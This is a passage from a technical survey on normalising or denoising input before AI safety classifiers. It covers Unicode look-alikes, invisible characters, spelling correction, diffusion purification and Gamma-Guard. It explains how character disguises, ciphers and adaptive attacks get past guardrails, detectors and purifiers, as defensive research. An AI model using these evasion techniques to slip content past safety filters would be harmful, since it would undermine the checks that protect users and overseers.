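$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to the true label) that any model in the family can reach without seeing the message. The second is the lowest that any model in the family can reach when it sees the message. Suppose half the messages in a set are harmful, and all of them are encoded in a way that no model in the family can decode. The best any model can do is give each label a probability of 50%. Its loss is then one bit with or without the message, so the usable information is zero. If a cleaner decodes the messages and a model can then label them perfectly, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information is one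 bit both before and after cleaning.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to datasets, argues that it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that the same training data can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing power.

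The ciphers that got past the guardrails in the Joint Research Centre study fit this account, because decoding would have turned the messages into text that the same guardrails handle well.

### When the classifier has trained on clean data

Most operators are in a simpler position than the one in Turgeman and Tirer's theorem because they download a guardrail or pay for a moderation service and don't retrain it. If the model was trained mainly on well-formed text, cleaning helps by making corrupted input more like its training data. Turgeman and Tirer set this case aside because an improvement is "trivially expected", but it is probably the most common reason to clean.

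Image classifiers show how large the effect can be. In *On the Relation between Color Image Denoising and Classification*, Wu, Timofte and colleagues (2017) added noise to 1,000 photographs and tested AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. AlexNet classified 59.2% of the original photographs correctly. The table gives its accuracy on the noisy copies and on copies cleaned by a denoiser that Wu and colleagues built.

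| Noise level | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| 50 | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| 130 | 2.2% | 36.3% |

Cleaning recovered most of the lost accuracy at medium noise. It made little difference at the lightest level, where there was little to recover, and an older denoiser designed for grey-scale images lowered accuracy there to 56.7%. At the heaviest level, even the better denoiser left AlexNet far below its original score.

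A test of this kind can't distinguish loss caused by noise destroying information from loss caused by the classifier never having learned to read noisy images. Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, separated the two by training a different simple linear classifier, using hand-designed image features, for each type and level of noise. Each classifier did best on the kind of noise it had trained on, so unfamiliarity was part of the problem. But none matched a classifier trained and tested on clean images, so noise had also made the task harder. Denoising both the training and test images helped slightly but didn't close the gap, probably because it smoothed away texture and detail.

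In other cases, nearly all of the drop in performance comes from the network's unfamiliarity with the noise. *The Lift Spectrum* (2026), a study of imaging with single-pixel sensors, measured how well a network could outline handwritten digits. The network's score fell from 57.9 to 36.0 when the researchers added noise, and retraining at the same noise level brought it back to 57.8. The noise had therefore destroyed very little of the information the network needed. The retrained network's score still dropped to 33.5 under heavier noise than it had trained on. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) likewise attributes a raw image classifier's poor results to training only on clean images.

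Retraining and cleaning can thus both address the same mismatch. Retraining requires access to the model and suitable labelled data, while cleaning also works in front of a commercial service that the operator can't change. Their benefits don't simply add up, because cleaning helps less if the classifier has already learned to read corrupted input, and it may produce input that is unfamiliar in a new way.

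*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested four modern speech recognisers on 500 medical recordings, with and without a denoiser. The tests covered the original recordings and nine noise conditions. Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. Even on the original recordings, it added 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points of error. With heavy background noise, it raised the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 8.8% to 25.8%. Whisper had trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, much of it presumably noisy.

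Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that the denoiser removed useful cues or added distortions. They tested only one denoiser, optimised for how speech sounds to people, so the result doesn't show that every denoiser would do harm. But it is a good reason to test a guardrail with and without cleaning before combining them, especially if the guardrail was trained on typos and disguised text.

### What cleaning can throw away

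A cleaner can also restore a message perfectly and still remove evidence about the sender's intent. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that 30% of harmful requests but only 0.5% of harmless ones have disguised keywords. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 requests, 300 harmful and 495 harmless ones would be disguised, so

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{disguised}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.30}{0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.005} \approx 0.38$$

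The disguise alone raises the probability that the request is harmful from 1% to about 38%. A classifier that sees only the cleaned copy doesn't have this evidence.

The loss matters most for ambiguous requests. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the wording of a cleaned request is five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. That wording alone raises the probability of harm from 1% to 4.8%, and most classifiers would let the request through. The disguise is 60 times as common among harmful requests, so if it is independent of the wording within each group, the two together raise the probability to about 75%.

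Ordinary typos, by contrast, are weak evidence of harm. If 25% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones contained a typo, finding one would raise the probability of harm only from 1% to 1.2%, so correcting it would discard almost no evidence. The amount of evidence cleaning destroys depends on how much more common the corruption is in one group than in the other, so removing a light disguise can destroy more evidence than repairing a badly garbled text.

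A disguise alone is still weak grounds for blocking a message. In the first example, blocking every disguised request would stop 495 harmless ones to catch 300 harmful ones. Granite Guardian's tendency to flag harmless leetspeak is an extreme version of this mistake. The calculation also depends on figures that few operators know and that attackers can change. If people start using look-alike characters for fun, or attackers switch to another disguise, a classifier that relies on an old estimate will overestimate the risk of messages containing those characters.

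An operator who cleans messages can keep most of this evidence by giving the classifier either a record of what the cleaner changed or both the original and cleaned messages. In the example above, a single flag for "disguised keywords" would be enough.

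## Which corruptions can fixed rules undo?

A fixed normalisation rule can reliably undo a corruption when the altered text has only one plausible original. An invisible character in the middle of an English word almost never belongs there, so deleting it restores the word. Fixed rules are less reliable for misspellings, which often have several plausible corrections, and they can't undo synonym substitutions, because a synonym doesn't show which word it replaced.

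### The steps of a normalisation pipeline

Most normalisation rules rely on Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. Tokenisers work from these numbers, so the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", which look the same on a screen, are as different to a classifier as "a" and "q". The table lists the usual normalisation steps, though many pipelines use only some of them.

| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves |
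|---|---|---|
| Delete invisible characters | words broken up by characters that take no space on the screen | every visible change |
| Replace look-alikes | letters borrowed from another alphabet, if the rule's table lists them | unlisted look-alikes, digits used as letters |
| Apply compatibility forms | full-width, circled and mathematical versions of letters | letters borrowed from another alphabet |
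| Remove combining marks | accents added to disguise a word | letters with a built-in stroke, such as the Polish "ł" |
| Collapse whitespace | repeated spaces | single spaces inside a word |
| Correct spelling | typos that produce a non-word | typos that produce another real word, synonyms |

Invisible characters include the zero-width space, which allows a line break, and the marks that set text direction. Unicode puts most of them in a single category, so one rule can delete nearly all of them.

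The look-alike step uses a table to replace each listed character with the Latin letter it resembles. The step misses most leetspeak because leetspeak uses ordinary digits, and a rule that turned every 0 into an "o" would corrupt actual numbers.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants of a character that may look different, such as a full-width "H" and an ordinary one. The normalisation algorithm breaks each character into its parts and puts any accents in a standard order. Two of the four standard forms, NFC and NFKC, then rejoin the parts. NFC uses only canonical equivalence, while NFKC also replaces compatibility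 variants with their ordinary versions.

NFKC doesn't replace look-alikes from other alphabets, because a Cyrillic letter is not a variant of a Latin one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested this on an AI-text detector, a model that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Look-alike characters fooled the detector 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC. An operator who runs only NFKC, a standard function in most programming languages, may wrongly assume that it covers look-alikes.

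To remove combining marks, a pipeline splits each accented letter into a base letter and its marks, then deletes the marks. A few letters, such as the Polish "ł" and the Scandinavian "ø", stay the same because Unicode encodes them as single letters with no separate mark to delete (Gorman and Pinter, 2024, *Don't Touch My Diacritics*).

Spelling correction involves the most guesswork. A simple corrector looks up each word in a dictionary, finds the entries closest to any word it doesn't recognise, and picks the most common one. "Kil" is one letter away from "kill", "kiln" and "kilo", so the corrector may choose wrongly. If someone types "form" for "from", the corrector changes nothing, because "form" is in the dictionary.

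*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these steps on a model that controls a robot arm, not a safety classifier. The attack changed a few characters in each command so that the robot carried out a different task. In simulation, it succeeded 95.1% of the time without cleaning, 92.4% after NFKC, 83.7% after whitespace normalisation, 58.3% after punctuation stripping and 31.8% after spelling correction. Spelling correction also reduced the robot's success rate on unaltered commands to 96.9% of its normal level.

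Replacing each command with the nearest one on a list of known tasks worked best, and cut the attack's success rate to 7.4%. A chatbot's safety classifier has no such list, because users can ask for anything.

### Why the order matters

Two steps can convert the same character differently, so their order can change the result. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of look-alike characters, known as confusables. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo, who develops a library for checking usernames, compared this list with NFKC and found 31 characters that the two convert differently. One is the long s of eighteenth-century printing, which looks like an "f". The list maps it to "f", and NFKC maps it to "s". If the look-alike step runs first, "test" written with a long s becomes "teft". If NFKC runs first, the word becomes "test", and the look-alike step leaves it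 unchanged.

The other 30 characters are decorative versions of the capital "I", zero and one. The list maps them to "l", "o" and "l" respectively, because it matches characters by appearance alone. Running NFKC first solves the problem for these 30 as well. But NFKC doesn't change Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes of the capital "I", so the list still turns them into a lowercase "l". A pipeline needs a table that maps them to "I" instead.

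The remaining steps also have a natural order. Invisible characters should be removed early, because a word that contains one won't match a dictionary entry. Whitespace collapsing should follow NFKC, which turns non-breaking spaces into ordinary ones. Spelling correction comes last because its dictionary lookup needs plain letters.

The pipeline's timing also matters. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised, for instance if the second begins with a combining accent. A classifier that reads a prompt together with a growing reply therefore needs to normalise the text again around each join.

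Existing software differs in how it normalises text before checking for look-alike characters. In a second post, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo reports that the browser engine Chromium checks text after converting it to a canonical form called NFD, the programming language Rust after converting it to NFC, and the web framework Django without normalising it first. An operator who combines a ready-made look-alike table with NFKC should check how they interact.

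### Testing the rules on both classes

Restoring the text should also restore a classifier's original error rates. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested this on nine AI-text detectors. These are not safety classifiers, but they also depend on tokens that a disguise can break up.

Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human texts and 720 machine texts from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean human texts, choosing it on half of those texts and checking it on the other half. Then they applied the same alterations to the human and machine texts without changing the thresholds.

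Most earlier tests altered only the machine texts. If $S(H)$ and $S(M)$ are a detector's scores for a random human text and a random machine text, and the subscript $a$ marks an altered text, the two kinds of test measure different probabilities (ignoring ties):

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{one-sided}} = \Pr\big(S(M_a) > S(H)\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{two-sided}} = \Pr\big(S(M_a) > S(H_a)\big)$$

One of the detectors uses log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and classifies predictable text as machine-written. On clean RAID texts, its AUROC was 0.752. When invisible characters were inserted into only the machine texts, the AUROC rose to 0.996, which looks like near-perfect detection. When they were inserted into both human and machine texts, it was 0.576, not far above chance. The detector labelled 98% of the altered human texts as machine-written, probably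 because the repeated invisible characters made any text look predictable. After normalisation, it mislabelled 1%.

The one-sided test alters only machine texts, so a detector can score well just by reacting to the alteration. Shill and Nandi examined 162 combinations of detector and alteration, and 39 of them appeared to improve detection in the one-sided test. None gave a significant improvement when both classes were altered.

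A safety benchmark that disguises only its harmful prompts has the same flaw. The threshold must also stay fixed, because choosing a new one for each kind of corruption can hide a rise in false alarms.

The direction of the error varied between detectors. A trained classifier based on the RoBERTa language model caught 23% of clean machine texts but none with invisible characters, and it flagged no human texts with invisible characters either. Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on clean text when it ran on a larger pair of language models instead of a small one, but it then flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts, compared with 2% on the small model.

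Normalisation exactly restored 97% of the RAID documents corrupted with invisible characters, and all nine detectors returned to their clean performance. Collapsing repeated spaces restored detection of texts with extra spaces to 90–100% of its clean level.

Shill and Nandi compared two tables of look-alike characters and got different results. One was a short table of 47 pairs that covers the characters used in RAID, and the other contained the 1,861 entries in Unicode's list that map to plain English characters.

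| Table | Look-alikes restored, RAID | Look-alikes restored, DetectRL | Clean texts changed, RAID | Clean texts changed, DetectRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 pairs | 99.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 1,861 entries | 99.9% | 98.0% | 15.3% | 2.0% |

The short table did well on RAID because it matched the attack. DetectRL is the more realistic case for an operator who doesn't know which characters to expect, and there the short table missed more than a third of them. (*Antares-Smaug* found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar disguises when it put sanitisers in front of a decision model.)

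But the pipeline with the long table increased false positives on clean human texts for four of the nine detectors, while the basic pipeline with the short table increased them for none. One of the four also produced more false positives when Shill and Nandi added whitespace collapsing to the short table, so the long table may not be the cause in that case. On RAID, the long table didn't improve overall detection of disguised texts either. Detection recovered to 80% to 105% of its clean level, compared with 86% to 104% for the short table.

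None of these normalisation rules restored any document altered by synonym substitution, because every replacement was an ordinary word. The substitution changed about a fifth of the words in a typical document and cut detection by Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, from 74% to 30%.

That drop may overstate the danger for safety classifiers. Binoculars relies on the predictable word choices of a language model, and synonyms remove that evidence. Synonyms don't change what a request for a weapon means, so a classifier that relies on meaning may still catch it. Detection by the two trained classifiers in the test fell much less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Code words are a harder case because their ordinary meaning may be harmless.

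### Normalising the training data

A developer can normalise the text that a classifier reads in use, the text it trains on, or both. Using the same pipeline for both keeps the two kinds of text alike, but *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a reason not to do so.

One AI-text detector was trained on 1.55 million texts, including many from RAID, which contains copies of the same documents with different alterations. Its pipeline replaces look-alike characters, simplifies punctuation, removes accents and invisible characters, and collapses whitespace. Running it on the training data made many altered copies identical to their originals, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained. The resulting training data contained no look-alike characters, invisible characters or extra spaces.

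Mady and colleagues tested all four combinations of raw and normalised text on RAID's hidden test set of 672,000 texts. Adding a branch of hand-designed features lowered detection in all four. The table shows the share of machine texts that the detector caught without that branch, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Training text | Text in use | All texts | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Invisible characters |
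|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |

Normalising only the training data was by far the worst choice, because the inputs in use then contained disguises that were absent from the training data. Training on raw text helped a lot, but the detector still missed about a quarter of the machine-written texts with invisible characters, even though its training data included that attack. Normalising the inputs in use removed the problem for both detectors.

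The evidence for normalising text when the detector is in use is stronger than that for training on raw text. Each comparison between raw and normalised use tested one trained model, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the result. Comparing the two kinds of training requires separate models, and in another test three runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The 2.1-point advantage of raw training when both detectors read normalised text could therefore easily be chance. It can't come from better handling of look-alikes or invisible characters, since both detectors did as well on those as on unaltered text. The normalised training set was also smaller, which may have contributed to the difference.

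Normalising text in use lowered detection by only 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of RAID's twelve categories, and made no measurable difference on other collections that contained no Unicode disguises. The speech denoiser in the previous section, by contrast, made even the original recordings harder to recognise. Fixed rules are safer in this respect because they leave most ordinary English text almost unchanged.

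Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a different tokeniser and needs no training on labelled examples, also improved. Its AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with invisible characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alike characters. But the table's scores for each alteration cover only machine texts, so they don't show how often the detector flagged human writing with the same characters as machine-written.

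For guardrail developers, these results favour keeping corrupted examples in the training data and also normalising input text once the guardrail is deployed. An operator who downloads a finished guardrail can only normalise the text, but in these tests that was enough to undo both Unicode disguises.

### Valid text that the rules damage

Both studies used English, and rules that are nearly harmless there can badly damage text in other languages. The 47-pair table replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, but those are ordinary letters in Russian. Applied to "мороз", the Russian word for frost, it would replace three of the five letters and leave a mixture of two alphabets. A filter for Russian would then receive damaged text in almost every message, including those nobody had disguised.

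Deleting accents can change what a word means. Gorman and Pinter give the example of the Greek words "νόμος" (law) and "νομός" (county), which differ only in the position of the accent. Some developers delete such marks because people often leave them out, or because software encodes them inconsistently. Deleting them can also make the input much shorter. In the tokeniser of Meta's LLaMA model, one Hebrew sentence went from 98 tokens to 42.

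But restoring the marks afterwards is unreliable. Gorman and Pinter cite word error rates of just over 10% for Hebrew and more than 40% for Vietnamese. They recommend encoding the marks consistently and keeping them. Consistent encoding alone slightly improved a Hindi grammar parser, from 87.09 to 87.38 on its standard score.

Even invisible characters have legitimate uses. Malayalam and Telugu use one kind to stop neighbouring consonants from merging into a single shape, and Marathi and Sinhala use another. Gorman and Pinter cite Kirov and colleagues (2024), who found that the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual language model, covers some South Asian languages poorly because it lacks both characters. A cleaning step presumably removed them from the training data.

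NFKC can change numbers. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10⁵" becomes "105", and expands fraction characters, so "1¼" becomes "11/4". These errors could matter to a classifier that judges a question about a drug dose. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and the related form NFKD ["must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text"]. It recommends NFC for general text and the other two only for restricted uses such as identifiers. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on preparing text collections for linguists, uses NFKC anyway but suggests recording the original characters as metadata.

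The Unicode steps are less likely to damage program code, because most of it is plain English letters, digits and punctuation that no Unicode normalization form changes. The other steps are more dangerous. Collapsing whitespace can remove the indentation that marks which lines belong to a loop in Python, and a spelling corrector may rename a variable. These changes may not matter much if only the classifier reads the cleaned copy, but they could break the program if the protected model receives that copy too.

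Names and identifiers are often not in a dictionary, and a small change can make one refer to someone else. In an example from paultendo, a look-alike table turns the username "account10", written with a decorative 1, into "accountlo". The post quotes Unicode's security standard, which says its look-alike mappings should not be used to normalise identifiers. The post recommends rejecting new usernames that contain look-alikes, which is reasonable because the person can choose another.

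An operator can avoid some of this damage by limiting where each rule applies. One of the sanitisers in *Antares-Smaug* replaced Cyrillic look-alikes only inside words that also contained Latin letters, so it left ordinary Russian words unchanged. A pipeline could also keep accents and invisible joiners in languages that need them, and skip whitespace collapsing and spelling correction inside blocks of code.

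## Does a learned denoiser do better than fixed rules?

A learned denoiser can repair damage that nobody has written a rule for, because it learns from examples what ordinary inputs look like. But it always returns something plausible, whether or not that is what the sender wrote. Researchers have tested this approach most rigorously on image classifiers, where the early gains shrank a lot once attackers took the denoiser into account. The most relevant result for safety classifiers comes from Gamma-Guard, an add-on for Meta's Llama Guard that repairs the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself.

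### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses an input into a compact code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trained one by adding random noise to clean images and rewarding the network for returning the clean version. If $X$ is a clean image, $N$ is Gaussian noise and $F$ is the network, training minimises

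$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(X + \sigma N) - X \rVert^2, \qquad \sigma \sim U[0, \sigma_{\max}]$$

The noise strength $\sigma$ varies from image to image so that the network doesn't learn to remove the same amount every time. Training needs no labels or examples of attacks.

Under this loss, the best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. This works well when only one clean image is plausible, but if a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, the average is a blur of both.

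Kalaria and colleagues describe a similar problem with photographs, where the autoencoder treats some real features as noise. In one example, an attack had made a classifier label an aeroplane as a truck. The autoencoder removed the attack but also part of the aeroplane, and the classifier then labelled the picture as a ship.

They therefore used the autoencoder as a guide instead of taking its output directly. Their method measures the gap between an image and its reconstruction, then adjusts the image in small steps to shrink the gap. On handwritten digits, a standard gradient-based attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.9%. Running the attacked images straight through the autoencoder restored accuracy to 91.2%, and the guided method restored it to 95.1%. Neither version lowered accuracy on clean digits by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

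The attacker in those tests knew the classifier but not the cleaner. Kalaria and colleagues report that the method also withstood an adaptive attack they designed, but they count it as an advantage that attackers can't easily compute gradients through the cleaning step. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that many such defences failed once attackers approximated the missing gradients.

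### Diffusion purification

Later purifiers mostly use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, first adds noise to the image up to a chosen step $t^*$. If $x_0$ is the incoming image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, the image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the image fades and noise replaces it. A trained network then works backwards from step $t^*$. At each step it estimates the noise, removes a little of it and, in the usual version, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier receives only the final result.

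An attack on an image consists of tiny changes, so a moderate amount of noise should swamp it while leaving the main shapes visible. Too little noise leaves the attack in place. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Turgeman and Tirer also used, against an attacker who could predict the noise. The classifier got 0.1% of attacked images right when purification stopped at step 10, 8.6% at step 50 and 35.3% at step 150.

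Purifying a picture with too much noise erases its content. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of a panda holding a bamboo stick after purification at several noise levels. With the standard model, the stick starts to disappear at level 4, and the panda is unrecognisable by level 16. The reverse process still turns heavy noise into a natural-looking picture, but that picture may belong to another class, which Nguyen and colleagues call purification error. *DiffAttack* (2023), which developed a stronger attack on purification defences, also found that a moderate amount of diffusion was best for robustness.

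### Why the claimed robustness shrank

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker has altered them within a set limit. In the original DiffPure tests, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, although the classifier had no training against attacks. A proper test has to compute gradients through every denoising step. This is slow and needs a lot of memory, so the first evaluations used approximations.

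*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended a more exact method. *ADBM* (2024) went further by using full gradients and averaging them over many random draws, because DiffPure adds different noise each time it runs. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) then asked what would happen if the attacker knew the exact noise the purifier would add.

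| Evaluation on CIFAR-10 | What the attack used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiffPure tests | approximate gradients | 71.3% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | gradients from fewer, longer denoising steps | 51.1% |
| *ADBM* | full gradients, averaged over many draws | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei | the exact random draws | 23.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | the exact random draws | 16.8% |

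The purifiers and classifiers differ somewhat between rows, so the table is better evidence for the overall decline than for any one gap. Liu and Wei tested a single system, which makes their comparison cleaner. Its robust accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker planned for a different random draw from the one the purifier used, and 23.7% when the draws matched. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

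Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of the purifier to find out where the protection came from. One adds random noise in both the forward and backward steps, and the other only in the forward steps. When the attacker knew the forward noise draws, the forward-only version lost almost all its robustness, while the other kept a good deal until the attacker also knew the backward draws. If the main defence were forward noise masking the attack, revealing the forward draws should have affected both versions about equally. They conclude that the purifiers protect mostly because their randomness makes them harder to target, and that they can be weak at removing the attack itself.

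Whether that is real protection depends on the attacker. Few attackers will know the random draws of a deployed system, so 16.8% is probably too pessimistic for an attacker with a single try. But many attackers get more than one. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) sent each attacked image through DiffPure ten times. For changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the classifier was right 66.6% of the time on average, but it was right on all ten tries for only 35.2% of images. Even without an attack, it was right 91.0% of the time on average, but on all ten tries for only 76.6% of images.

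A random purifier in front of a safety classifier would have the same weakness, since someone who needs one harmful message to get through can send it again. An operator could reuse the same random draws for identical messages, but a slightly altered copy would still get new ones.

### Purified images are not restored images

When the attacker knows the noise, the remaining protection doesn't seem to come from recovering the original image. Liu and Wei found that purification increased the average distance between attacked images and their clean versions from 1.08 to 3.64. The purified images also looked less like the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity.

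They explain the remaining protection by compression. For a fixed set of random draws, let $f$ be the purifier, $x_0$ a clean image and $\eta$ a small change to it. The compression rate is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lVert f(x_0+\eta) - f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

At a rate of 0.25, two slightly different copies of an image end up a quarter as far apart as they started, even if both have moved away from the original. The classifier then has a smaller difference to react to. Stronger purification brought the copies closer together and protected better. Between step 10 and step 150, the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

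Two papers fit this account. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they smooth or redirect a change more often than they reverse it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) studied software that checks a person's identity by voice. In its preliminary test of a diffusion purifier with the denoising half switched off, adding noise alone gave most of the robustness.

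A purified input is therefore poor evidence of what the sender sent. That may not matter when a classifier only has to tell aeroplanes from trucks, because a picture of almost any aeroplane would get the right label. It matters more for a safety classifier, whose decision can depend on one word or on a small object in a picture.

### Replies from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier purifiers added too little noise. Their system, NADD, adds much more, then pulls the image back towards the input during the reverse process so that it doesn't turn into something else. The pull aims at a random point at a set distance from the input, because aiming at the input itself would rebuild the attack. The point is far enough away to avoid this but near enough to keep the subject. The pull also has to stop before the end, because robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero when it ran to the last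 step.

On CIFAR-10, NADD reached 59.5% robust accuracy under an attack that averages over random draws. The best earlier diffusion purifier in the comparison reached 55.8%, and DiffPure reached 46.8%. On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.2%, about two points above the previous best system. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on a high-end graphics processor, while that earlier system runs the diffusion model eight times and takes 47 seconds. A second per picture may be acceptable for occasional uploads, but a large service would need a lot of computing to run NADD on every picture.

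This is a modest improvement over the re-evaluated figures but doesn't restore the original 71%. Classifiers trained directly on attacks still did better on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, at up to 66.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that extra noise helps partly by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. Liu and colleagues removed that effect by revealing the random draws. NADD's main results don't include that test, and Nguyen and colleagues leave testing against attackers who tailor their changes to the correction step for future work.

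Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust the incoming image in repeated small steps until a diffusion model rates it as natural. Each step aims at a blend of two denoised versions. If $u_c$ comes from heavy noise and $u_f$ from light noise, the target is

$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

The heavy-noise version has lost more of the attack but also more of the detail, and $\gamma$ controls how much detail the blend restores. Accuracy on clean images was only 82.3% with $\gamma = 0.5$. With $\gamma = 1.5$, it was 93.1%, and accuracy under attack was 87.0%. Raising $\gamma$ to 3.0 reduced accuracy under attack to 55.8%, which Wesego and Rooshenas attribute to the blend amplifying unstable differences between the two versions.

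These figures are much higher than NADD's, but they depend on the attack. The basic version scored 88.3% in the main test, where the attack took a shortcut through the purifier's steps, and 71.1% on 128 images when the attack followed every step. A variant with an extra model of what attacks look like still scored 87.5%. It also scored 90.1% against a recent attack that uses smooth, natural-looking changes, while standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, but that test covered only 64 images. The extra model learns from generated attacks, so a very different attack might do better against it. All these attacks averaged over the random draws without having access to them, so the scores aren't comparable with the 16.8% above.

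### A learned cleaner against a fixed rule

Räber and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between learned and fixed cleaning. Compressing and decompressing an image can remove an attack because compression discards fine detail. JPEG does this by fixed rules, while newer compressors are neural networks. Some of these networks are trained to stay close to the original pixels, and others are trained to produce a realistic image, filling in plausible texture where detail is missing.

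The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier under the most effective adaptive attack on each compressor. The column headings give the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel, out of 255 brightness levels.

| Compressor | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (fixed rules) | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior (learned, low realism) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC (learned, high realism) | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
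| CRDR (learned, low realism) | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR (learned, high realism) | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

Hyperprior did worse than JPEG, so learning alone didn't guarantee an advantage. More realism helped in both families of compressors. HiFiC beat Hyperprior, which Räber and colleagues treat as its low-realism counterpart, and the high-realism version of CRDR beat the low-realism one. These compressors involve no randomness, so the result can't be explained by randomness making them harder to attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that invented texture hides the attack and that realistic pictures stay closer to what the classifier trained on. Even with the best compressor in the table, the classifier was wrong on about two thirds of pictures at the smallest change and on more than nine tenths at the largest.

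That robustness would have a different drawback for a safety classifier. A compressor can replace the leaves on a tree with other leaves without harming anyone, but if it fills in a blurred label on a bottle or a half-hidden object in someone's hand, it may create or remove what the classifier is meant to detect.

In speech, learned cleaning has failed even without an attacker, as Chondhekar and colleagues found with medical recordings.

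### Gamma-Guard

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) moved the denoiser inside the safety classifier. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Lv and colleagues found that attacks shifted these embeddings before the first layer, but the effect on the verdict was barely visible until about layer 27 of 32, when it began to grow quickly. They therefore chose to correct the text's representation early.

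Their adapter adds a small correction to the embedding $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x), \qquad \Delta(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces 4,096 numbers to 512, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to 4,096. The gate $\gamma$ is a single learned number that starts at or very near zero, so the classifier initially behaves as it did without the correction. Training then increases $\gamma$ as far as the correction proves useful. Because $\gamma$ is the same for all inputs, the correction also applies to clean text.

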